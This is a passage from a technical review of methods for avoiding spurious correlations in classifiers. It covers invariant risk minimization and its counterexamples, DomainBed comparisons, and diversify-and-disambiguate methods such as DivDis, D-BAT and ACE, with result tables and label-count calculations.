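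Suppose there are two spurious features, greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. Cows average +3 on greenness and +1 on brightness in the first environment, and +1 and +3 in the second. Camels' averages are the negatives of these. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but the sum of the features averages +4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. A classifier can therefore pass the test by using the sum, but it fails in a third environment where cows average −3 on greenness and −1 on brightness.

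Real images have very many features that could be spurious, so the number of environments would have to be very large. The nonlinear result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the intended features on inputs near the training environments and follows the ERM rule everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as d_e grows. In one version with 100 spurious dimensions, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four training inputs in a million. But in environments far enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets almost everything wrong.

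This proves that such a predictor exists and that the IRM objective may favor it, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them.

### A counterexample with two bits

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that more environments do not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour, with labels of +1 and −1. In their counterexample, the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases everywhere. Colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% in the test environment. They calculated the solutions exactly, as if the data were unlimited, and obtained these losses (half the mean squared error):

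| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. Its prediction has the sign of the digit, with magnitude 0.956 when digit and colour agree and 0.294 when they disagree. In the first environment, the correct averages have magnitudes 0.946 and 0.385, so the prediction is slightly too large in magnitude when digit and colour agree and too small when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes, however reliable the colour is. They would violate the full constraint, which compares the average label separately for each value of the features.

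Adding training environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time does not change the IRMv1 solution, however many are added. The exact calculation predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM, but in experiments with neural networks on the corresponding images, it did about as well.

With limited data, small random differences between samples mean that no useful rule is exactly invariant. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the disagreement rates in a solvable problem by at most half a percentage point, only the rule that always predicts zero satisfied the exact form of the IRMv1 constraint. So the penalty weight λ must be large enough to suppress the spurious feature but not so large that it suppresses every feature.

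Even IRM's full constraint can leave more than one candidate. Kamath and colleagues constructed a problem with two features that are each invariant on their own but not together. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment. If θ is negative throughout training, IRM selects the second feature, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

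### Is it better than well-tuned ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had helped to invent IRM, compared it with ERM and seven other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a test suite, DomainBed, from seven image datasets, each divided into environments. They held out one environment at a time for testing, trained on the others, and gave every method the same network designs and the same number of tuning attempts. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

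"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared empirical risk minimization (ERM) with invariant risk minimization (IRM) and other methods. When settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. The paper attributes ERM's strength partly to larger networks, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

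IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST depended on how the settings were chosen. When they were chosen by accuracy on held-out training data, ERM averaged 52.0% across the three environments and IRM 51.8%. When they were chosen using data from the hidden environment, ERM averaged 58.5% and IRM 70.2%, the best result of all nine methods. Models that use colour do better on held-out training data, so choosing settings by that accuracy undoes the effect of the penalty. For IRM, the missing information about which rule to prefer came from labelled data from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

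Defenders of invariance methods reply that DomainBed mostly doesn't test whether a classifier avoids spurious features. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed's datasets don't deliberately link a spurious feature to the label. They test, for example, whether a classifier trained on photographs can handle sketches. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) suggests that ERM does well on benchmarks whose test environments resemble mixtures of the training ones. In its experiments with digits, standard methods failed when the correlation between colour and label was reversed in the test environment. Adding another training environment with the original direction of correlation helped little, but adding one with the reversed correlation removed most of the gap.

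In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), Ahuja, Wang and colleagues give a more precise answer. If only the mix of inputs changes between environments, while the relation between the full input and the label stays the same, ERM and IRM converge on the same rule and need similar amounts of data. They differ when the label influences a spurious feature, as in Colored MNIST, or when a hidden factor influences both. In those cases, ERM remains wrong even with unlimited data, while IRM approaches the intended rule if there are enough environments. In experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST, IRM did about as well as ERM on the version where only the mix of inputs changed, and much better on the other three.

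Label noise may also matter. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that uniformly random label errors make ERM worse, while some competing methods are less affected. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong by design, which makes it a favourable test for IRM.

Evidence from more realistic data is weaker. With clinical records, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that domain generalization methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the researchers had added an extremely strong spurious correlation. Even then, the methods did much worse than ERM trained on data without that correlation. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study in natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, where IRM improved little on ERM. These results fit the account of Ahuja and colleagues, but they leave few practical cases where IRM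 has a proven advantage.

### When the spurious feature does not vary

IRM assumes that spurious correlations change between the training environments while the intended relation does not, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) emphasizes. Otherwise, "a spurious feature can also look invariant" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

A modified version of Colored MNIST shows how this comparison can favour the wrong pattern. Suppose colour disagrees with the label in 20% of the images in both training environments, while the digit disagrees in 25% of the first and 15% of the second, perhaps because the second set was labelled more carefully. Among images of the colour that usually goes with label 1, 80% have that label in both environments, so colour passes the test. Among images of the digits 5–9, 75% have label 1 in the first environment and 85% in the second, so the digit fails.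 IRM with the full constraint would keep the colour and discard the digit. If colour then disagreed with the label in 90% of new images, the model would be right only 10% of the time. Similarly, if the environments were pools of raters, a mistake that every pool overlooked equally often would look invariant.

When the two features are perfectly correlated in every environment, the test can't reject either one. If every cow in every country stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule and the shape rule both have zero loss. Both also have zero penalty, because no rescaling can improve a perfect prediction.

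Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove a more general version of this in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If a model's total training loss is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the derivative can change. So a large network that fits all its training examples has a small penalty, whichever features it uses. Group DRO has the same weakness.

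### Attempts at repair

Some alternatives to IRM compare average losses across environments. Risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalizes the variance of these losses, and Cheng et al. (2026) describe it as more stable in practice than IRM. But unlike IRM, it assumes that the causal rule has the same average loss in every environment, which is false in the example with X₁ and X₂. There the causal rule has squared errors of 10 and 20, because Y is noisier in one environment. The rule "predict X₂" has an error of 1 in both, so V-REx favours the spurious variable. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to V-REx and several other methods.

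Yoshida and Slavakis try to make IRMv1 work when the environments are too similar. They square the derivative for each example before averaging, so that errors on different examples can't cancel. The resulting penalty is an upper bound on the old one, but if the labels are noisy, it is above zero even for the intended rule. They then exaggerate the differences between environments. With two environments, one setting of their method replaces the sum of the penalties with twice the larger minus the smaller, which imitates a more extreme environment than either. A second version adds the variance of the penalties instead.

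On data like the example with X₁ and X₂, the first version cut the error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22 when the environments were fairly similar, but only from 1.42 to 1.01 when they were even more similar. On Colored MNIST, the second version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. The gains largely disappeared on PACS and VLCS, two collections of ordinary pictures. The second version scored 75.9% on PACS, compared with 76.7% for ERM, and 58.4% on VLCS, compared with 57.7% for ERM. These differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

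Exaggerating the difference between environments only helps if there is a difference. If a spurious rule has zero penalty in both environments, twice the larger penalty minus the smaller is still zero. Another limitation is that researchers designed IRM, V-REx and related methods mainly for classifying images and tables. Cheng et al., in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, write that nobody had adapted these methods to language models that generate text and learn through LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

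## How can a few labels choose among deliberately different hypotheses?

Group DRO and IRM each train a single model. When the intended and spurious features agree on every training example, that model learns one rule even though the training data don't favour it over the alternative. DivDis ("Diversify and Disambiguate") first trains several hypotheses that all fit the training labels but give different answers on unlabelled new data. It then uses a little extra information, such as a few labels, to pick one.

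### Making the hypotheses differ

DivDis uses one neural network with several output heads, each of which is one hypothesis. The heads share every layer except the last, so they all receive the same features, but each makes its own prediction from them. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments.

Each training step takes a batch of labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and changes the network's weights to reduce a sum of three terms:

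Σ_i L_fit(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i).

L_fit is the ordinary loss of head f_i on the labelled examples, so every head has to fit the training data. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the other two terms, which depend only on the heads' answers to the new inputs. L_MI is the mutual information between the answers of two heads:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b)) ].

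Here p(a, b) is the share of new inputs on which head i answers a and head j answers b, while p_i(a) and p_j(b) are the shares for each head separately. Mutual information is zero when the answers are statistically independent, meaning one head's answer does not help predict the other's.

Suppose the new photographs show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background produce all four pairs of answers equally often, so their mutual information is 0. Two heads that classify by background always agree, and their mutual information is log 2, about 0.69. The penalty therefore pushes one of them towards another feature that fits the training labels.

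Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible would be simpler, but a head could then follow the background and reverse its answer on every new photograph. It would disagree completely with an ordinary background head while using the same feature. The mutual information penalty would again be log 2 for this pair, because either head's answer still determines the other's. Complete disagreement would also be wrong for the animal and background rules, which ought to agree about cows on grass and camels on sand.

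Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved a version of this for a simple task in which the first hypothesis has already learned the spurious rule. If the two features agree on half of the new inputs, a second hypothesis trained for independence learns the intended rule, and one trained for opposition learns the spurious rule in reverse. (Opposition works better if the features disagree on all of the new inputs.)

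Independence has a loophole too. A head that answers "cow" for every new photograph is independent of every other head, because its answer never varies. A flexible network may manage this while still fitting the training photographs. The third term closes the loophole by comparing the head's answers with the expected mix of labels, p₀:

L_reg(f_i) = Σ_a p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / p₀(a) ].

If the developer expects equal numbers of cows and camels, this term is zero for a head that predicts each animal half the time and log 2 for one that always predicts "cow". Lee and colleagues usually took the expected mix from the training labels. A rough guess was good enough on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy stayed close to 80% even when they set the expected share at 10%.

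The heads become different only during training. In one test, the labelled points lay only in the upper left and lower right of a square, so either coordinate predicted the label, while the unlabelled points covered the whole square. Both heads learned much the same diagonal boundary for about the first hundred steps, then separated, and each came to rely on a different coordinate. A step of this training takes about twice as much computation as a step of ERM because the network processes two batches.

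### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues mostly choose a head by using labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree most. For each new input x, they sum the pairwise differences between the heads' predictions, Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|. Someone labels the m inputs with the highest totals, and the developer keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the running example, cows on sand and camels on grass would have the highest totals.

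A single classifier's uncertainty would be a worse guide to which inputs need labels than disagreement between hypotheses. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious feature also bases its confidence on that feature, so it can be confident and wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on the background can confidently mislabel a cow on sand. The mistake becomes visible only when another hypothesis gives a different answer.

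Labelling random inputs is simpler, and people can do it before training begins. But it uses some labels on inputs where the heads agree, which doesn't help choose between them. Lee and colleagues compared the two strategies on Shah and colleagues' stacked images of digits and vehicles, here called MNIST-CIFAR. One label on the most disputed image was enough to find the better head, whereas random labelling needed up to 32 labels.

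The developer can also inspect which part of the input each head uses. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that influenced a classifier's answer. On a randomly chosen MNIST-CIFAR training image, both heads gave the same label, but the highlighted region was the digit for one and the vehicle for the other. A person who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can choose the right head from this image alone, without new labels.

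Inspection is less dependable when people don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Maps of influential image regions revealed the tag and the stripes to someone checking for them, but worked less well for the blur. The maps also sometimes made a sound model appear to rely on a spurious cue. In a 200-person study, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants who had not been told about possible cues.

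Comparing two DivDis heads is probably easier than judging one model, since a difference between their maps shows where to look. But MNIST-CIFAR is an unusually easy case because its two features occupy separate halves of the image. A map of regions could not distinguish a head that uses an object's colour from one that uses its shape.

### Results under complete correlation

To create complete correlations, Lee and colleagues removed all the exceptions from the training sets of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. They also built four tasks from CelebA, each with its own pair of intended and spurious attributes. The unlabelled new data came from the original validation sets, which do contain exceptions. This table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data:

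| Task (intended / spurious feature) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis without L_reg | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird / background) | 7.0% | 47.1% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (open mouth / lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CelebA (attractive / smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| CelebA (heavy make-up / big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
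| MultiNLI (meaning / negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% |

DivDis did better than ERM and group DRO on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. On the sixth, wavy hair, it did worse than both. ERM had its best score on that task, which suggests that ordinary training already favored the intended feature and that forcing the heads to differ reduced accuracy overall. The regularizer raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points on four tasks and made little difference on the other two.

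Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis on Waterbirds with complete correlation, using a network pretrained on ImageNet, and got 81.3%, close to the original result. The same network trained from scratch reached only 28.9%, so the result depends heavily on features learned in pretraining.

DivDis needed few labels to choose among its hypotheses. Lee and colleagues compared it on Waterbirds and one CelebA task with two other ways of using labelled examples from the new data. One added minority examples to the training set and ran ERM, and the other retrained the last layer (DFR). DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy with 4 labels than either alternative had with 128.

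The likely reason is that DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two finished classifiers, while DFR uses them to fit all the weights of a new layer. However, DivDis also had information from the unlabelled photographs, which neither alternative used.

On MNIST-CIFAR with complete correlation, DivDis scored above 75%, while ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than chance (50%). As Lee and colleagues added more images with the unusual combinations to the training set, the gap closed.

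### Why different random seeds are not enough

A much older way to get several hypotheses is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random points and usually vote or average their predictions. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, an ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. When Lee and colleagues used labels on disputed photographs to select the better network, as in DivDis, this accuracy rose only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis itself. Neither network had learned to rely on the bird, so there was no good candidate to select.

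A larger ensemble can fail in the same way. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) arranged four small images in a square: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and an object such as a vehicle. Each of the four was enough to predict the training label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds and tested them on squares in which only one image still matched the label. When that image was the digit, the best network scored 99.7%. For each of the other three images, even the best of the 32 scored about 50%, which is chance.

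Teney and colleagues' method also trains several models to differ, but it needs no unlabelled data. It compares the models' input gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would change the answer. Two models that use the same part have gradients pointing in similar directions, so training penalises the dot product of the gradients to encourage the models to use different parts. With 32 models, the best scores were 95.6% for the digits, 81.8% for the house numbers, 69.2% for the clothes and 61.1% for the objects. Choosing among the models is a separate step.

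The method did badly in Lee and colleagues' tests. With two models on Waterbirds, it had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, slightly below the ordinary ensemble. When the researchers doubled the width and height of the four-part images, its 16 models learned only the digits and stayed near chance on the other features. DivDis with four heads reached 96.5%, 73.0%, 69.2% and 52.7% on the same images, so it learned three of the features clearly and the fourth hardly at all. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger inputs make it harder to compare gradients but not answers.

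These tests do not settle which kind of penalty is generally better. Lee and colleagues used their own implementation of the gradient method, with only two models on Waterbirds, although Teney and colleagues had found that more models help. On the original small images, 96 models with the gradient penalty beat DivDis with four heads on three of the four features. DivDis also had unlabelled images in which the four parts varied independently. In a different task, adapting trained models to unlabelled test images, *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a gradient penalty the most effective of several ways to keep models different.

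### Results without an artificial correlation

The task in Camelyon17 is to detect tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. The training set has 455,954 labelled images, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. DivDis, which also used unlabelled images from outside the training hospitals, reached a test accuracy of 90.4%. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled images reached 86.7%, and the rest scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. DivDis chooses its head using labels (16 by default) that the other methods did not get, so the comparison slightly favours DivDis.

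The gain was smaller on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung in patients with and without a drain. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with a collapsed lung than to a random patient without one. For patients without a drain, AUC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis. For those with a drain, it stayed at about 0.90. The unlabelled set contained equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain, so whoever prepared it had to know about the drains already.

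DivDis had mixed results on the standard Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks, where the correlation is incomplete. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% when Lee and colleagues tuned it for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and 81.0% when they tuned it for average accuracy. Just Train Twice lost about 24 points under the same change, so DivDis depends much less on group labels for tuning. On CelebA, however, DivDis reached only 55.0% with either kind of tuning. That is better than Just Train Twice tuned for average accuracy, but far below Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

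One possible explanation is that the standard CelebA task does not have two rules that fit the data. Many women in the photographs have dark hair, so a classifier that used only gender would often be wrong on the training data. DivDis requires every head to fit the labels, and Lee and colleagues warn that the heads won't diversify when only one function fits them. If the correlation is incomplete and group labels are available, a developer would probably do better with group DRO, which reached about 89% on this benchmark.

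### How many labels does the choice take?

If two heads disagree on an input, a correct label for that input is enough to reject one of them. With more heads, the best input to label is the one that splits the remaining heads most evenly. Each label then removes about half of them, so eight heads need three labels and K heads need about log₂ K.

This procedure is called generalized binary search. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives conditions under which some input almost always splits the remaining heads nearly evenly, so a constant multiple of log K labels is enough. Without these conditions, the search can be much slower. If each head differs from all the others only on one input of its own, a label may remove only one head, so K heads can need K − 1 labels.

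For heads that give definite yes-or-no answers, DivDis's disagreement score is also highest when the heads split evenly. Unlike this search, though, DivDis selects all m inputs at once instead of using each answer to choose the next input. The selected inputs may then all divide the heads in the same way, making most of the labels redundant. This always happens with two heads, but it does no harm, because one correct label on a disputed input decides between them and the other labels only guard against labelling errors.

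Labelling errors raise the number. Suppose each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and one of two heads is right on every disputed input. The developer labels several such inputs and keeps the head that matches the majority. With five labels, the choice is wrong if at least three of them are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The chance of choosing the wrong head is 20% with one label, 10.4% with three, 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine. Choosing among eight heads in three rounds of five labels each would give a 16% chance of at least one wrong decision. Collecting more labels does not average out errors that all labellers share.

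Both calculations assume that one head is always right. Lee and colleagues prove a bound that allows every head to make mistakes and uses labels on random inputs. Let Δ be the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best on the new data. To pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that a measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). If no head's measured rate is off by that much, the best head comes out ahead. Adding this chance over the N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

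For two heads with Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 36 labels, but the number actually needed can be far smaller. If one head is always right and the other is wrong on half of the inputs, five correct labels on random inputs are enough. The choice can fail only if the heads agree on all five inputs, which has a probability of about 3%. The bound depends much more on the gap between the best two heads than on the number of heads. With 20 heads and the same Δ, it rises only to 54 labels, while with two heads and Δ = 0.05, it rises to 3,506. However, a developer who can't distinguish two heads that similar loses little accuracy by choosing the wrong one.

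*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how many labels are needed for a more general version of the problem, finding the best of many existing models for a new dataset. Its method, CODA, estimates how often each model confuses one class with another, then picks the example whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. The model CODA chose came within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy with fewer than 25 labels in over half of 26 tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80% of them. Earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands.

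These figures suggest that a developer could use many more than two heads, but more heads have not helped so far. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in DivDis beyond two heads, and its accuracy fell as the number rose towards 64.

A developer can also lower a head's weight when it makes a mistake, so that one bad label doesn't eliminate it. Nowak's more robust search does this for each hypothesis after every mismatch. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyRe, a similar method for reward models. HyRe takes a weighted average of the heads, with each weight proportional to exp(−number of mistakes). A head that has made three more mistakes than another has about a twentieth of its weight.

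One test of HyRe used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. With 100 heads added to a two-billion-parameter reward model, a plain average of the heads scored 87.1%, below the original model's 88.4%. Reweighting the heads with five labelled comparisons from each kind of task raised the score to 88.5%, and using ten raised it to 89.7%. On four other datasets, including photographs from wildlife cameras and satellites, reweighting did not improve on the plain average. The paper suggests that no weighting of the heads could produce the behaviour those datasets required.

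## When does the set of hypotheses include the intended one?

Labels can only help us choose among the hypotheses that training has produced. If both heads classify by the background, we can't find one that classifies by the animal, even with a thousand labelled photographs of cows on sand. Benoit and colleagues therefore consider the first stage, which produces the different hypotheses, the most critical.

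Covering every hypothesis that fits the training data is infeasible, because a flexible network can fit all the training photographs and still label new ones in any way. N new photographs therefore allow 2^N different sets of yes-or-no answers. Requiring the hypotheses to differ from one another helps less than it seems to. Benoit and colleagues use a construction from coding theory to prove that there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses, any two of which disagree on at least half of the new photographs, with none right on more than half. With four new photographs, for instance, one of the seven hypotheses gets every photograph wrong and the other six get exactly two right.

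DivDis usually does much better than this worst case because training a neural network doesn't produce arbitrary labellings. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies the near-optimal networks that particular training procedures reach, noting that computing the full set is generally intractable. Whether training reaches the intended hypothesis depends on the disagreement loss, the unlabelled new data and the network.

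### Training a second model to disagree with the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) at about the same time as DivDis. It trains separate networks one after another. The first network, h₁, learns by ERM. The second, h₂, minimizes its ordinary loss on the training data plus α times the average, over the unlabelled new inputs, of

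−log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ].

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ assigns to answer 0, and α is the weight of the disagreement term. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer independently from its own probabilities. If both models assign a probability of 0.9 to a photograph showing a cow, the probability of different answers is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead assigns 0.9 to a camel, the penalty falls to 0.20.

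D-BAT searches for the training-consistent hypothesis that differs most from a first model on new data, by training a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible. If some hypothesis fits the training data and also labels the new data correctly, the first model's error on the new data can't exceed its disagreement with the hypothesis D-BAT searches for. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that the search finds the intended feature in a simple case. If colour and shape predict the label equally well in training, the first model uses colour, and the new data contain only objects whose colour and shape suggest different labels, the second model learns shape.

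In these experiments, D-BAT trained two models and kept the one with the higher validation accuracy:

| Task | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, stacked with digits | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles, stacked with digits | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the vehicles, the last column comes from training on unlabelled images that paired digits with frogs, cats and other things, but never with cars or trucks. With this training, D-BAT did only a little better than chance.

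In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later proved that two losses similar to D-BAT's can fail to find the most strongly disagreeing model when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. Both losses are sound with two classes. They propose replacing these losses with −log(1 − p₂(y)), where y is the first model's answer. They point out that D-BAT's own loss has no formal guarantee. However, one of its multi-class versions reduces to their replacement loss when the first model is certain, so the problem may matter little for D-BAT.

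### How often the features disagree

The mix rate is the share of the unlabelled new data on which the competing features disagree. If 100 new photographs include five of cows on sand and five of camels on grass, and the other 90 show these animals on their usual backgrounds, the mix rate is 0.1. The theorem about colour and shape assumes a mix rate of 1.

Benoit and colleagues compared independence with opposition on a simple task in which each input is a point in a square. The intended rule divides the square with a vertical line, and the spurious rule, which the first model has learned, divides it with a horizontal one. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second model learns the vertical line, while a version of DivDis that also trains its models in turn learns a diagonal 45 degrees from vertical. At 0.75, the DivDis line is still 34 degrees from vertical. It becomes vertical only at 0.5, where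 D-BAT's second model just reverses the spurious rule.

The same pattern appeared on stacked digits and vehicles, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best. Changing the weight of the disagreement term did not recover the lost accuracy. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, while the sequential DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1% at the same rates. Both fell to about 74% when the new data contained no disagreements.

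### Disagreeing only where the heads already differ

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the method of Daniels and colleagues, asks the heads to disagree on a limited number of new inputs and leaves them alone on the rest. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which determines that number. For two heads and a yes-or-no task, the loss on the new data is

(1/k) Σ_{i∈T₀₁} [ −log p₁(0|xᵢ) − log p₂(1|xᵢ) ] + (1/k) Σ_{j∈T₁₀} [ −log p₁(1|xⱼ) − log p₂(0|xⱼ) ].

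T₀₁ contains the k inputs on which the heads are most likely to answer 0 and 1 respectively, and T₁₀ contains the k inputs on which they are most likely to answer 1 and 0. Let 0 stand for "camel" and 1 for "cow". With a batch of 64 new photographs and a lower bound of 0.1, one update goes as follows:

1. Both heads classify a batch of labelled training photographs, which gives the ordinary loss.
2. Both heads classify the 64 new photographs. Suppose that for a cow on sand, head 1 gives "cow" a probability of 0.6 and head 2 gives it 0.4. The probability that head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 "camel" is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For a cow on grass, where the heads give "cow" 0.95 and 0.9, it is only 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.
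3. The algorithm divides the lower bound equally between the two kinds of disagreement, so k is 64 × 0.05, rounded down to 3. It selects the three photographs with the highest probability for each kind. Suppose the cow on sand is one of them.
4. The algorithm treats the selected disagreement as if it were the correct answer. Head 1 gets the label "cow" for this photograph and head 2 gets "camel", at a loss of −2 log 0.6 = 1.02. A gradient step on the total loss makes both heads more confident in these answers.

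Each batch has a new selection, so a small initial difference between the heads grows into a large one, while the cow on grass doesn't train the heads to disagree. In most of the experiments, the lower bound started at 0 and rose to its full value during training.

Daniels and colleagues give two further reasons for this design. First, confident answers push the boundary between classes into regions with few inputs, and the researchers assume that human categories also have such gaps between them. Second, ACE can train both heads at once, whereas D-BAT is unstable when trained that way. Training D-BAT's models one after the other works badly if neither feature is much easier to learn than the other, because the first model learns a mixture of the two features and the second learns to disagree with that mixture.

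### Which losses favour the correct pair

A scoring rule is proper if the true answer gets the best possible score. Daniels and colleagues apply this idea to pairs of heads. Under a proper loss, no other pair has a lower loss than one in which one head follows the animal perfectly and the other follows the background perfectly.

DivDis meets this condition only if the two features are independent in the new data, since otherwise their mutual information is above zero. If a share a of the photographs show cows and a share b show grass, independence requires a mix rate of

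a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b,

which is 0.5 when cows and camels are equally common. D-BAT meets the condition only at a mix rate of 1. ACE meets it whenever its lower bounds for the two kinds of disagreement don't exceed their true rates, because the correct pair then really does disagree on all the selected inputs.

The following table shows the size of the problem for balanced data. It gives the disagreement penalty that the correct pair would receive if each head were 99% sure of every answer:

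| Loss | Mix rate 0.1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis (mutual information) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The values of 0.02 and 0.04 would fall to zero if the heads made their predictions with complete confidence. The larger values would remain, so training can reduce them only by moving a head away from the correct rule. Setting the lower bound too high is especially harmful, because ACE then trains the heads to disagree confidently about ordinary cows on grass.

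Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that being proper is a weak requirement. Plain ERM also satisfies it, because a pair of identical background heads and the correct pair both have zero training loss.

### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation: points on a grid, digits stacked with clothes, digits stacked with vehicles, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They set the mix rate of the new data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran every configuration with three random seeds. They scored the two heads on both the intended and the spurious feature, and measured the gain over ERM. They used labelled test data to decide which head counted as the "animal" head and which as the "background" head, so the scores don't reflect mistakes a developer might make in choosing a head.

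The results mostly followed the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE with a lower bound of 0.5 beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below that. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1 and got worse as the rate rose, although its loss was proper throughout. A bound far below the true rate is safe in theory, but it uses only a few of the available disagreements.

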